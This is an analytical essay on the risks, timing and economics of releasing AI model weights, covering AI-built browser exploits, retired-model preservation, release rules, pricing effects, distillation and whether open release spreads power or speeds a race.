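Defenders also had a warning in June, when Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview had built working attacks from 8 of 18 recent Firefox fixes. Firefox and Chrome have since moved to weekly updates, which shortens the time between a fix becoming public and reaching users, but GLM-5.3 built its fastest working attack in 12 hours.

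### Why an old model can become more dangerous

A published model keeps every ability it had at release, and using those abilities usually gets cheaper. Mozilla estimates that the price of the cheapest model at the level of GPT-4 fell about 60-fold in 45 months, halving every seven or eight months. At that rate, an attack that costs $1,000 today would cost about $335 a year from now. But prices sometimes rise. In August 2026, DeepSeek more than doubled its price for output. The 60-fold drop also includes the effect of new, more efficient models, not just cheaper ways to run old ones.

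In AISI's tests, on tasks that both models solved every time, DeepSeek's V4-Pro cost $0.28 per task, while Claude Opus 4.5, a closed model five months older, cost $12.50. Lower hardware requirements also widen access. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports an August 2025 finding that models small enough to run on a home graphics processor match the best models from a year or less earlier.

People also learn to get more out of a model. In the Lyptus study, raising GPT-5.3 Codex's limit from two million tokens to ten million increased the length of hacking tasks it could handle from 3.1 hours of a human expert's time to 10.5 hours. *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) attributes Mozilla's results both to better models and to better ways of directing them and filtering their output. Anyone with a copy of an old model can apply such methods to it.

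Further training can improve a model even more. Z.AI built GLM-5.3 on the same base model as GLM-5.2 and attributes the whole improvement to later training, according to noze's *GLM-5.3*. The two models were released about two months apart. Few attackers could match the work of a company like Z.AI, but they could use a model that an honest group had improved, as METR warned about gpt-oss.

A developer that tested a model at its closed launch therefore cannot assume that the results still hold a year later, and would need to test it again with current tools and ample computing power. A model of a given strength does have fewer targets for hacking as defenders fix the software flaws it can find, provided that people install the fixes. But these fixes do not reduce the danger from knowledge the model can provide, such as how to produce a poison.

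### The case against keeping open models behind

Ben Brooks, writing in AI Frontiers in August 2025, objects to the idea that developers should open models only after better closed ones exist. He accepts that an open model is easier to misuse than an equivalent closed one and that nobody can withdraw it. But he thinks the evidence about catastrophic risk was too uncertain to justify restrictions. In his view, experts disagreed widely, protections outside the model still worked, and even the best models gave wrongdoers only a negligible advantage.

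Brooks weighs this against a drawback he considers much more certain. If the best models are always closed, every business, researcher and public agency that needs them has to rent them from a few large companies and goes without the benefits of having its own copy. He would permit powerful open models by default and restrict one only when it poses an unacceptable risk that less burdensome measures can't reduce.

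His factual premise now looks weak for hacking. Within 14 months of his article, a model that anyone can download was building attacks on a current browser for about $1,000 each. The evidence for biology is still much less clear, as the laboratory trial with beginners showed, so his demand for proof is harder to dismiss there. But that demand, like the standard in the open-weights letter, may be met only after the weights are public.

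The argument about dependence doesn't rely on that premise, but its strength depends on the length of the lag. If open models trail by four months, a business that insists on holding its own copy gives up fairly little. But the lag is short because companies such as Moonshot and Z.AI publish models close to the best available. If every developer waited until comparable open models existed, nobody would publish the first one, and the lag would grow until somebody published anyway. Developers that wait are therefore relying on competitors that accept more risk.

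Brooks's alternative is closer to the cautious view than his conclusion suggests. He would accept requiring developers of the most capable models to have outsiders evaluate them before release, share the findings with bodies such as CAISI and AISI, and record the reasons for their decision.

### What should happen to retired models?

The case for opening a model looks strongest when its developer is about to switch it off. In a forum post titled *Proposal*, an independent developer in the Netherlands asked Google to publish the weights of Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash, under a licence allowing research and preservation, when it retired the models on 17 June 2026. Google would no longer pay to run them, researchers could continue to study them, and programmers who had built on them could run them on their own hardware.

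The request had a reasonable safety case in terms of general ability, because the open-weight model Kimi K2.6 had passed Gemini 2.5 Pro's ECI score of 146.7 two months before the retirement date. The post also argues that publication would shift responsibility for safety from Google to users, which might help Google in court but would not prevent any harm.

OpenAI's customers have made similar requests, but some of them doubt that the company would agree, because an old model may reveal methods that its current ones still use. This weakens the claim that a developer loses little by releasing a model once newer ones have overtaken it. A retired model brings in no revenue, but its architecture can still be a trade secret, and attacks developed on it may also work on its successors.

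The Dutch developer's title also mentions escrow, an arrangement in which a third party keeps a copy and hands it over only under conditions set in advance. Software companies use it for source code, so that customers can keep using the software if a supplier goes bankrupt. For a model, the conditions might be that the company closes or that the model passes a safety test. Escrow would preserve the model without releasing it to everyone. But the third party would have to guard the weights as well as the developer did, and researchers would gain nothing before the handover unless the third party let them run experiments.

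Anthropic has chosen to preserve weights without publishing them. It released Claude Opus 3 in March 2024 and retired it on 5 January 2026. Paying users of its chat service can still use the model, according to *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. Others can apply for API access, which Anthropic says it intends to grant liberally.

Anthropic's reasons go beyond the convenience of users and researchers. The company is unsure whether its models have any moral status, so as a precaution it conducts "retirement interviews" with them about their preferences. Opus 3's answers expressed an interest in writing outside conversations with users, so Anthropic gave it a newsletter and planned to post its essays weekly for at least three months. Anthropic acknowledges that the context can bias such answers.

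Continued hosting lets users keep the model they valued, but it has the usual limits of structured access because Anthropic can end it and outsiders cannot study the weights. Hosting is also expensive. Anthropic says the cost rises roughly in line with the number of models it serves, and it has not promised to keep hosting other models. Escrow or plain storage costs much less per model, so most retired models are more likely to be escrowed or stored than hosted.

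### Three rules for choosing the moment

A developer that intends to open a model eventually can tie the release to a date, to the model's retirement or to a test.

| Rule | What decides the moment | What customers can plan for | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed delay | The calendar | A known date | The date arrives before anyone has dealt with a danger |
| Release on retirement | Demand and the cost of hosting | Only what the developer announces | The model is unprofitable but still dangerous, or never officially retires |
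| Release on passing a test | Evidence about the model | Nothing until it passes | The test is too easy, or misses what later tools make possible |

A fixed delay is easy for outsiders to check, which may be why developers have mostly kept promises of this kind. But a suitable length is hard to choose in advance. Z.AI's two-week delay was too short for most outside testing. A year would be long enough, but by then customers would probably have an equally good open model from another developer. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts Z.AI's temporary limit with the rules at OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before using their most capable hacking models and have set no end date for the requirement.

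Tying release to retirement usually means a longer wait. Opus 3 was almost two years old when Anthropic retired it, and the June 2025 version of Gemini 2.5 Pro was due to last one year. The length of the wait doesn't directly depend on how dangerous the model is, because companies retire models to save money. A company could retire a model early because it was too expensive to run, even if it was unusually good at biology. A promise to publish on retirement also gives the company a reason to keep an old model nominally in service. xAI has similar control over timing, since it can decide when a successor to Grok is "fully available".

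Only testing addresses whether the model is safe enough to publish, and test results can overstate or understate its abilities. Irregular found that memorised code played a part in about 80 per cent of GLM-5.3's successes at finding flaws deliberately added to open-source code. Such successes can exaggerate how well a model finds flaws in unfamiliar software. AISI, by contrast, thinks its own tests slightly underestimate open models because it made no special effort to get the best performance from them.

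The rules work better together. A developer could announce the earliest date on which it might publish the weights, far enough ahead for outsiders to test the hosted model and for defenders to use it. It would then test the model again, using hostile fine-tuning and the best tools available at the time, and publish only if the model stayed within limits set before launch. If the model had not passed by the time the developer wanted to stop hosting it, the developer could place the weights in escrow until the model passed.

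## How does opening a model change competition?

The developer of a closed model is its only seller, so it can raise its price until customers would switch to a different model. Once it publishes the weights, it has to compete with other hosts of the same model. A host that charges much more than its running costs then risks losing customers to a cheaper one, and no host's price has to cover what the developer spent on training.

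### How far prices and revenue can fall

*The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026) describes this effect for R1, which DeepSeek released in January 2025. Because anyone could host R1, the cost of renting processors limited its price. DeepSeek itself charged $2.19 per million output tokens, compared with $60 for OpenAI's closed o1-preview.

Nagle and Yue (2025), in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, studied OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to many models. Weighted by use, open models there cost about 84 per cent less than closed ones. They attribute this gap to competition between hosts, although customers may also choose open models for work that a small, cheap model can do.

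Prices cannot stay below the cost of running the model, and large models can be expensive to run. Taboga reports that a standard set of tests cost $2,437 on Kimi K3, 29 per cent less than on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol but almost four times as much as on xAI's closed Grok 4.5. K3 used about twice as many tokens as a typical model. These were Moonshot's launch prices, set before other companies could host K3, but they show that an open-weight model is not always the cheapest choice.

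An invented example shows what a developer could lose. Suppose customers buy 10 trillion output tokens a month from a closed model at $4.25 per million, the price that *Meta Sparks A Price War* gives for Meta's Muse Spark 1.1. The developer takes in $42.5 million a month. It then publishes the weights, competition brings the price down to $2, and the developer keeps 30 per cent of the business:

10 trillion × 30% × $2 per million = $6 million

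Some licences, such as Moonshot's and Meta's, require large hosts to sign an agreement, which lets the developer charge them a fee. The table assumes that every host pays and that customers buy the same amount.

| Situation | Price per million tokens | Developer's own sales | Fees from hosts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed | $4.25 | $42.5 million | – | $42.5 million |
| Open, no fee | $2 | $6 million | – | $6 million |
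| Hosts pay 20% of their revenue | $2 | $6 million | $2.8 million | $8.8 million |
| Hosts pay $1 per million tokens, and all prices rise by $1 | $3 | $9 million | $7 million | $16 million |

At a price of $2, even all of the hosts' revenue could not make up the loss, because together they take in only $14 million. A fee per token brings in more if it raises everyone's price, but hosts that the licence exempts could keep selling at $2. If the licence exempts companies earning up to $20 million a year, each exempt host could sell 10 trillion tokens a year, so a dozen could supply every customer in the example.

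Profit falls faster than revenue. If producing a million tokens costs $1.50, the developer's monthly profit before training costs drops from $27.5 million to $1.5 million without a fee, or to $11.5 million with the $1 fee. Lower prices usually increase demand, but without a fee, total use would have to grow about sevenfold to restore the original revenue.

Revenue can fall even if no customers leave. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026) argues that a credible open alternative strengthens customers' bargaining position whether or not they switch. It cites industry reports that DeepSeek has set the level of API prices in China since early 2025, even for customers who never switched to it. If the developer in the example kept every customer by matching the $2 price, it would still lose more than half its revenue.

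The pressure also reaches other companies that sell similar models. Taboga compares how share prices moved after R1 and K3. In late January 2025, Nvidia fell 17.0 per cent as investors worried that cheaper training would reduce demand for chips. When Moonshot announced K3 in July 2026, Nvidia fell only 4.6 per cent, but two Chinese competitors fell much further: MiniMax by 17.1 per cent and Zhipu AI, which makes the GLM models, by 35.1 per cent. Alibaba, Tencent and Xiaomi, which also publish models but have other large businesses, lost no more than 1.3 per cent.

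Other news also moved share prices on those days, including company earnings and an escalation of the war between the United States and Iran, so Taboga does not attribute these figures to the models alone. The pattern is still plausible, because a free alternative threatens a company that sells little besides a model more than one whose customers also rely on its cloud services, apps or devices.

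### Why a company may open a model anyway

Companies that earn their money elsewhere can more easily afford the revenue they lose by opening a model. In 2023 Mark Zuckerberg said he did not expect Llama to bring in much revenue in the near term and wanted to build the technology into all of Meta's products (Habibi, 2025, *Open Sourcing GPTs*). Smaller businesses adapted Llama for marketing on Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, so Meta benefited without having to sell the model, according to TechTarget's *With Llama 4, Meta ups stakes in open model race*.

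Zuckerberg's stated reasons for returning to open weights in August 2026 were more political. He said he wanted to spread control over AI and keep American open models ahead of Chinese ones. Nolan thinks Meta may also have been trying to regain momentum after its recent models fell short of OpenAI's and Anthropic's, and to reassure investors. Financial Express' *Meta Muse Spark Open is trending on social media* interprets the licence as a way to attract developers while stopping cloud companies from freely profiting from Meta's research. These two explanations are compatible with Zuckerberg's, but they are inferences.

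A company may also want to push down its rivals' prices. When Meta launched its paid API in July 2026, Zuckerberg said that other developers' pricing was "very extreme" and had "very high margins". This is good evidence that Meta wanted to undercut competitors, which its advertising revenue helps it do. But he was explaining the low price of a model that was still closed, so his remarks are only indirect evidence of why Meta later published the weights.

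Nvidia benefits differently, by selling processors to companies that run open models. It signed the July letter against restrictions on open weights, which publicly argued for competition and security. *Open-weight models are the hottest thing in AI* (Gillin, 2026) reports that in September Nvidia paid nearly $13 billion for Hugging Face, a website that hosts more than three million models. Its commercial motive is probably that more open models mean more buyers for chips. Taboga's finding that demand for AI processors did not decline after R1 supports this reasoning.

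Among Chinese developers, Baidu gave a commercial reason for openness, saying that a good open model makes people curious to try it. Alibaba earns money from its open Qwen models by charging customers to run them on its cloud. Moonshot's motive is less certain because the company did not answer Scientific American's questions. Brookings researcher Kyle Chan inferred that open weights appeal to Chinese developers partly because American export controls have left them short of chips, and open weights let other companies run the models on their own servers. President Xi Jinping has also encouraged the practice, calling for "open source, collaboration and sharing" at a conference in Shanghai in 2026.

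Musk's rule of opening each Grok model after releasing its successor explains the timing of xAI's releases but not the reason for them. His lawsuit against OpenAI shortly before the first release suggests that he may have wanted to contrast xAI with OpenAI. The later ban on using Grok 2 to train other general-purpose models suggests that xAI wanted developers to adopt the model without helping its competitors. Both points are inferences, and the evidence of xAI's motives is weaker than the evidence of Meta's or Baidu's.

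### Wide use and little revenue

Mozilla said in July 2026, introducing the first edition of its report, that open models account for roughly a third of real-world AI use but only 4 per cent of revenue. The Open Source Initiative's summary of the same report gives their share of use as 20 per cent of tokens. Nagle and Yue's 2025 data from OpenRouter also show open models with about 20 per cent of tokens, and with less than 5 per cent of revenue. ITPro's *Open source AI models are cheaper than closed source competitors* gives Nagle and Yue's revenue figure for closed models as roughly 96 per cent.

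The lower share of use fits the revenue figure better. If open models had 20 per cent of tokens and 4 per cent of revenue, they earned one-sixth as much per token as closed models, which matches the price difference that Nagle and Yue found. With a third of tokens, they would have earned one-twelfth as much. Mozilla may therefore have combined a newer figure for use with an older one for revenue.

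Developers of open models receive only part of that 4 per cent, because much of it goes to outside hosts that paid nothing towards training.

Use of open models has since grown quickly on some services. In August 2026, eight of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter had open weights, and seven of those came from China, according to Mozilla's September edition. Gillin reports that open models' share of traffic through a similar service run by Vercel rose from 7 per cent in December 2025 to 56 per cent in August. But customers of such services can change models easily, and OpenRouter handled just under 1 per cent of the market in Nagle and Yue's study. Their traffic data also exclude models that people run on their own machines and most chatbot subscriptions.

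Download counts are an even less direct measure of success. Zuckerberg said in March 2025 that people had downloaded Llama a billion times, according to PYMNTS's *Meta Adds ‘Multimodal’ Models to Its Llama AI Stable*, yet a year later Meta launched its next major model as a closed one. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) analysed five years of weekly Hugging Face downloads and found that the combined share of Google, Meta and OpenAI had fallen sharply. Independent developers and communities gained share, as did Chinese companies in 2025. A company can therefore attract many users with an open model without keeping them for its next one.

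Nagle and Yue also estimated how much customers could save by switching from closed models to cheaper open models that scored better on benchmarks. If everyone who could make such a switch did so, average prices would fall by more than 70 per cent. Applied to the whole market, the saving would be about $24.8 billion for 2025, though other methods gave estimates between $20.1 billion and $48.3 billion.

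This figure probably overstates what customers could gain. It is based on the assumptions that a small sample represents the market and that benchmarks capture what customers need. MIT Sloan notes that it also leaves out the cost of switching. Nagle considers that cost a valid reason to stay, because companies build whole systems around the model they use. Mozilla's survey suggests there are practical difficulties too. While 79 per cent of developers used open models, only 51 per cent had put one into a working product, compared with 63 per cent for closed models.

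When a developer opens its main product, its customers can move to another host without the work of changing models, so it could lose business faster than the slow uptake of other open models suggests. Meta's customers had a little more reason to stay, because Muse Spark Open was a retrained version that they would have needed to test again.

### A model of when firms open their models

Habibi developed a mathematical model that applies well to formerly closed AI models. In each period, a company with a closed AI model either opens it permanently or keeps it closed and decides again in the next period. A weaker open model is already available for free.

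Many businesses can use language models in their products, but some benefit more than others. Habibi places them on a line from 0 to 1, with those that benefit most near 0. A business at point x that uses a model of quality q earns

e^(−γx) × (qk)^α − k − P

where k is what it spends on computing, P is the price of access, γ is how quickly the benefit declines along the line, and α is how strongly quality and computing increase income. The company owns the businesses from 0 to m, so m represents its size. It uses its own model for free in those businesses and may sell access to the rest.

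If it opens the model, it earns nothing from access, but outsiders help to improve the model. The value of opening is

O(q) = F + β × O(q + ψK + φE)

Here F is this period's profit from the company's own products, and β discounts future profits. K is the company's computing, E is outsiders' computing on the open model, and ψ and φ are how much K and E, respectively, improve the model.

If the company keeps the model closed, it sells access to N outside customers and can still open the model later. But it improves the model alone, while outsiders improve the free rival, whose quality is b:

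C(q, b) = F + P × N + β × max[O(q + ψK), C(q + ψK, b + φE)]

The company opens the model when O is greater than C. The result depends mainly on its lead over the free rival, because a customer will pay only for the extra profit that the better model brings. In Habibi's equations, that amount is proportional to

q^(α/(1−α)) − b^(α/(1−α))

With his main value of α, 0.45, and a free model of quality 100, the expression is zero for a closed model of quality 100, about 3.5 for one of quality 110 and about 7.0 for one of quality 120. A company with a small lead can charge little for access, so it gains more from outside help. If the lead is large enough, selling access is worth more, so the company keeps its model closed.

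Medium-sized companies are the most likely to open their models. A company with few products of its own gains little from a better model and prefers to sell access, while a very large one needs little outside help to improve its model. Habibi suggests that even the largest technology companies belong in the middle group, because language models have so many uses.

The theory also predicts that a company with a small lead profits from a thriving open community, while one with a large lead profits from holding that community back, for example by lobbying for restrictions. Meta signed the July letter, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were not among the original signatories. This fits the prediction, though the companies' views on safety could also explain it.

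Habibi's data on past releases support the basic idea. For every 10 points by which a model led the best open model on a 100-point benchmark, its developer was 10 to 11 percentage points less likely to open it. Big technology companies were more likely to open their models than other businesses. After Meta released LLaMA in February 2023, language-model researchers also became an estimated 40 to 140 per cent more active on the code-sharing site GitHub. LLaMA began as a gated release and leaked a week later, so this increase cannot show how much difference unrestricted access made.

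The theory seems to explain Muse Spark fairly well. In July 2026 Muse Spark 1.1 scored 51 on Artificial Analysis's index and the open-weight Kimi K3 scored 57, so Meta had limited power to charge for its own model. But Habibi leaves out several things that mattered to Meta, including fees from hosts, income from its own API after the release, and rivals' strategic responses. He also assumes that outside improvements reach the original developer, although a business that improves an open model can often keep its version private.

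In *The Economics of AI Foundation Models*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025) present a theory in which a developer sets both a fee and a degree of openness, and a business that builds on the model gradually learns to use it better. If this learning is weak, the developer opens the model fully and charges a high fee before the business leaves for a rival. If it is stronger, the developer keeps the high fee but restricts openness to make leaving harder. If it is very strong, the developer charges a low fee and opens the model further, because the business will want to stay.

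A law requiring full openness could do harm, because a developer that can no longer keep its customers has no reason to offer them a low fee at the start. It may charge more, and businesses may build less on its model. Xu and colleagues find that this problem can disappear when businesses can transfer their experience to another model. That situation may be more realistic for published weights, since a customer that changes host keeps the same model.

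### What rivals learn from the weights

While Muse Spark 1.1 was closed, Meta did not disclose its size or design. The release of Muse Spark Open revealed both. Arab48 reports that each specialised layer of the model contains 256 small networks, called experts, and uses eight of them at a time. Competitors can now examine these choices and measure how well they work. If the licence allows, they can also train the model further for their own products. The weights do not show what data Meta used, how it trained the model or which experiments failed.

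Competitors can also distil a closed model through its API, and this can be cheap. At $4.25 per million tokens, 10 billion tokens of answers would cost $42,500. The host's main protection is therefore its ability to notice unusual use and close the account, rather than the price it charges.

An API mostly lets a rival imitate a model, for example by distilling it, which means training another model on its outputs. A rival with the weights can distil the model without the developer knowing. It also learns more from each question, because it can use the model's next-word probabilities as well as its answers. It may not need to distil the model at all, since it can build on a copy.

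The dispute over distillation divides developers partly by market position. Chan (2026) reports in *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes an open-source approach on AI* that Anthropic accused DeepSeek of using the technique in 2026, and that the Trump administration promised action against Chinese companies that distil American models. Zuckerberg replied that "you can learn from anything you can observe". But a company that trails the leaders stands to gain more by learning from their models than it would lose by letting others learn from its own.

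### Does opening models spread power?

Zuckerberg supports open models because he sees a danger in a few people, companies or governments controlling extremely capable AI. According to Griffin and Wagner's *5 key takeaways from Mark Zuckerberg's 6,500-word manifesto on AI*, he argues that history gives little reason to trust an absolute power to provide for everyone, and that there is "no such thing as a singular benevolent superintelligence". In his view, most other developers build AI for companies and governments, which would strengthen institutions at the expense of individuals. He argues that giving billions of people their own capable AI would restore the balance and increase competition.

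Open weights give people some independence from the developer, since it cannot take back their copies. But Meta acts on only part of Zuckerberg's argument, because it keeps its strongest models, Wonder and Wonder Full, closed. If power comes from having the best AI, Meta still reserves that power for itself. Nolan (2025), in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful’*, had already reported Zuckerberg's view that the risks of superintelligence called for caution about which models to open.

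Another objection is that few people can run the largest models. In Mozilla's survey, the most common obstacle to using open models was the cost of computing and infrastructure, which 27 per cent of developers named. People without the hardware can choose among hosts. Free Press Journal's *Meta Releases Muse Spark Open* lists seven API services that offered the model at release. Having several sellers is better than having only one, but users still depend on a company with a data centre.

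Power may also move to companies that control other parts of the industry. Nvidia supplies many of the chips and now owns the main website for downloading models, and the payments company Stripe agreed to buy OpenRouter in August 2026. Foster (2025), in *Openness in AI and downstream governance*, argues that large companies use openness strategically and keep much of their power over businesses that depend on their models. He still expects those businesses to gain useful skills and technology, because the leading companies are competing so intensely.

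In a reply to Zuckerberg's essay, Daly rejects the idea that the only options are control by an elite and distribution by Meta. Governments could also regulate risky uses, require independent audits, make companies liable for harm and pay for public research. These measures would limit what powerful companies can do even if their models stayed closed. But they would not give anyone a copy of a model, so they cannot replace open weights for people who distrust their government as much as they distrust the companies.

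### Could open release speed up a race?

Publishing a strong model gives competitors a better starting point and reduces the leader's advantage. The leader then has a reason to release its next model sooner, possibly with less testing. Taboga reports that American companies responded to K3 with rapid product releases, and to R1 partly by publishing open-weight models. This is consistent with a race, but several of those companies were already releasing models frequently, and quick releases do not prove that they tested less.

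Opening models could also slow investment. If a good model is free, a new one has to be much better to earn back its cost. In an extension of Habibi's theory, small companies stop developing new models as the free ones improve, and only larger companies still find it worthwhile. Open release would then increase competition among businesses that use AI while leaving the development of the strongest models to fewer companies. So far, low-priced open models have not reduced demand for closed ones enough to have this effect. After R1's release, use of closed models kept growing along with use of open ones.

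The effect on a race also depends on the model's age and strength. Opening the best model available helps every competitor that was behind it, while opening an older model after others have published better ones gives the leaders little reason to hurry. Muse Spark Open was closer to the latter, although its design could still help smaller companies.

### Four forms of access compared

The table applies the invented example to four ways of giving outsiders access. It assumes that gated weights go only to researchers, who may not sell access.

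| Form | Who can sell access | Developer's monthly revenue | What rivals can use |
|---|---|---|---|
| API access | The developer and its chosen partners | $42.5 million | Answers, until the developer stops them |
| Gated weights | The developer and its chosen partners | About $42.5 million, unless the weights leak | What approved researchers publish |
| Restricted licence | Small hosts freely, large ones by agreement | $6 million to $16 million, depending on the fee | The weights, within the licence's limits |
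| Permissive release | Anyone | $6 million | The weights, for almost any purpose |

API access preserves the developer's income and helps rivals least, but customers still depend on one company. Releasing weights under gated access, as with AlphaFold 3, gives researchers more independence without creating new sellers.

Permissive release creates the most price competition and helps rivals most. Under a restricted licence, customers can still choose among hosts, but competition is weaker because the developer can influence the price through its fees and may refuse to make an agreement with a large competitor. However, a developer that expects to recover some of its revenue may be willing to open a stronger model than it would release under Apache 2.0. This could be why Meta chose Apache for the small Muse Glimmer and its own licence for Muse Spark Open.
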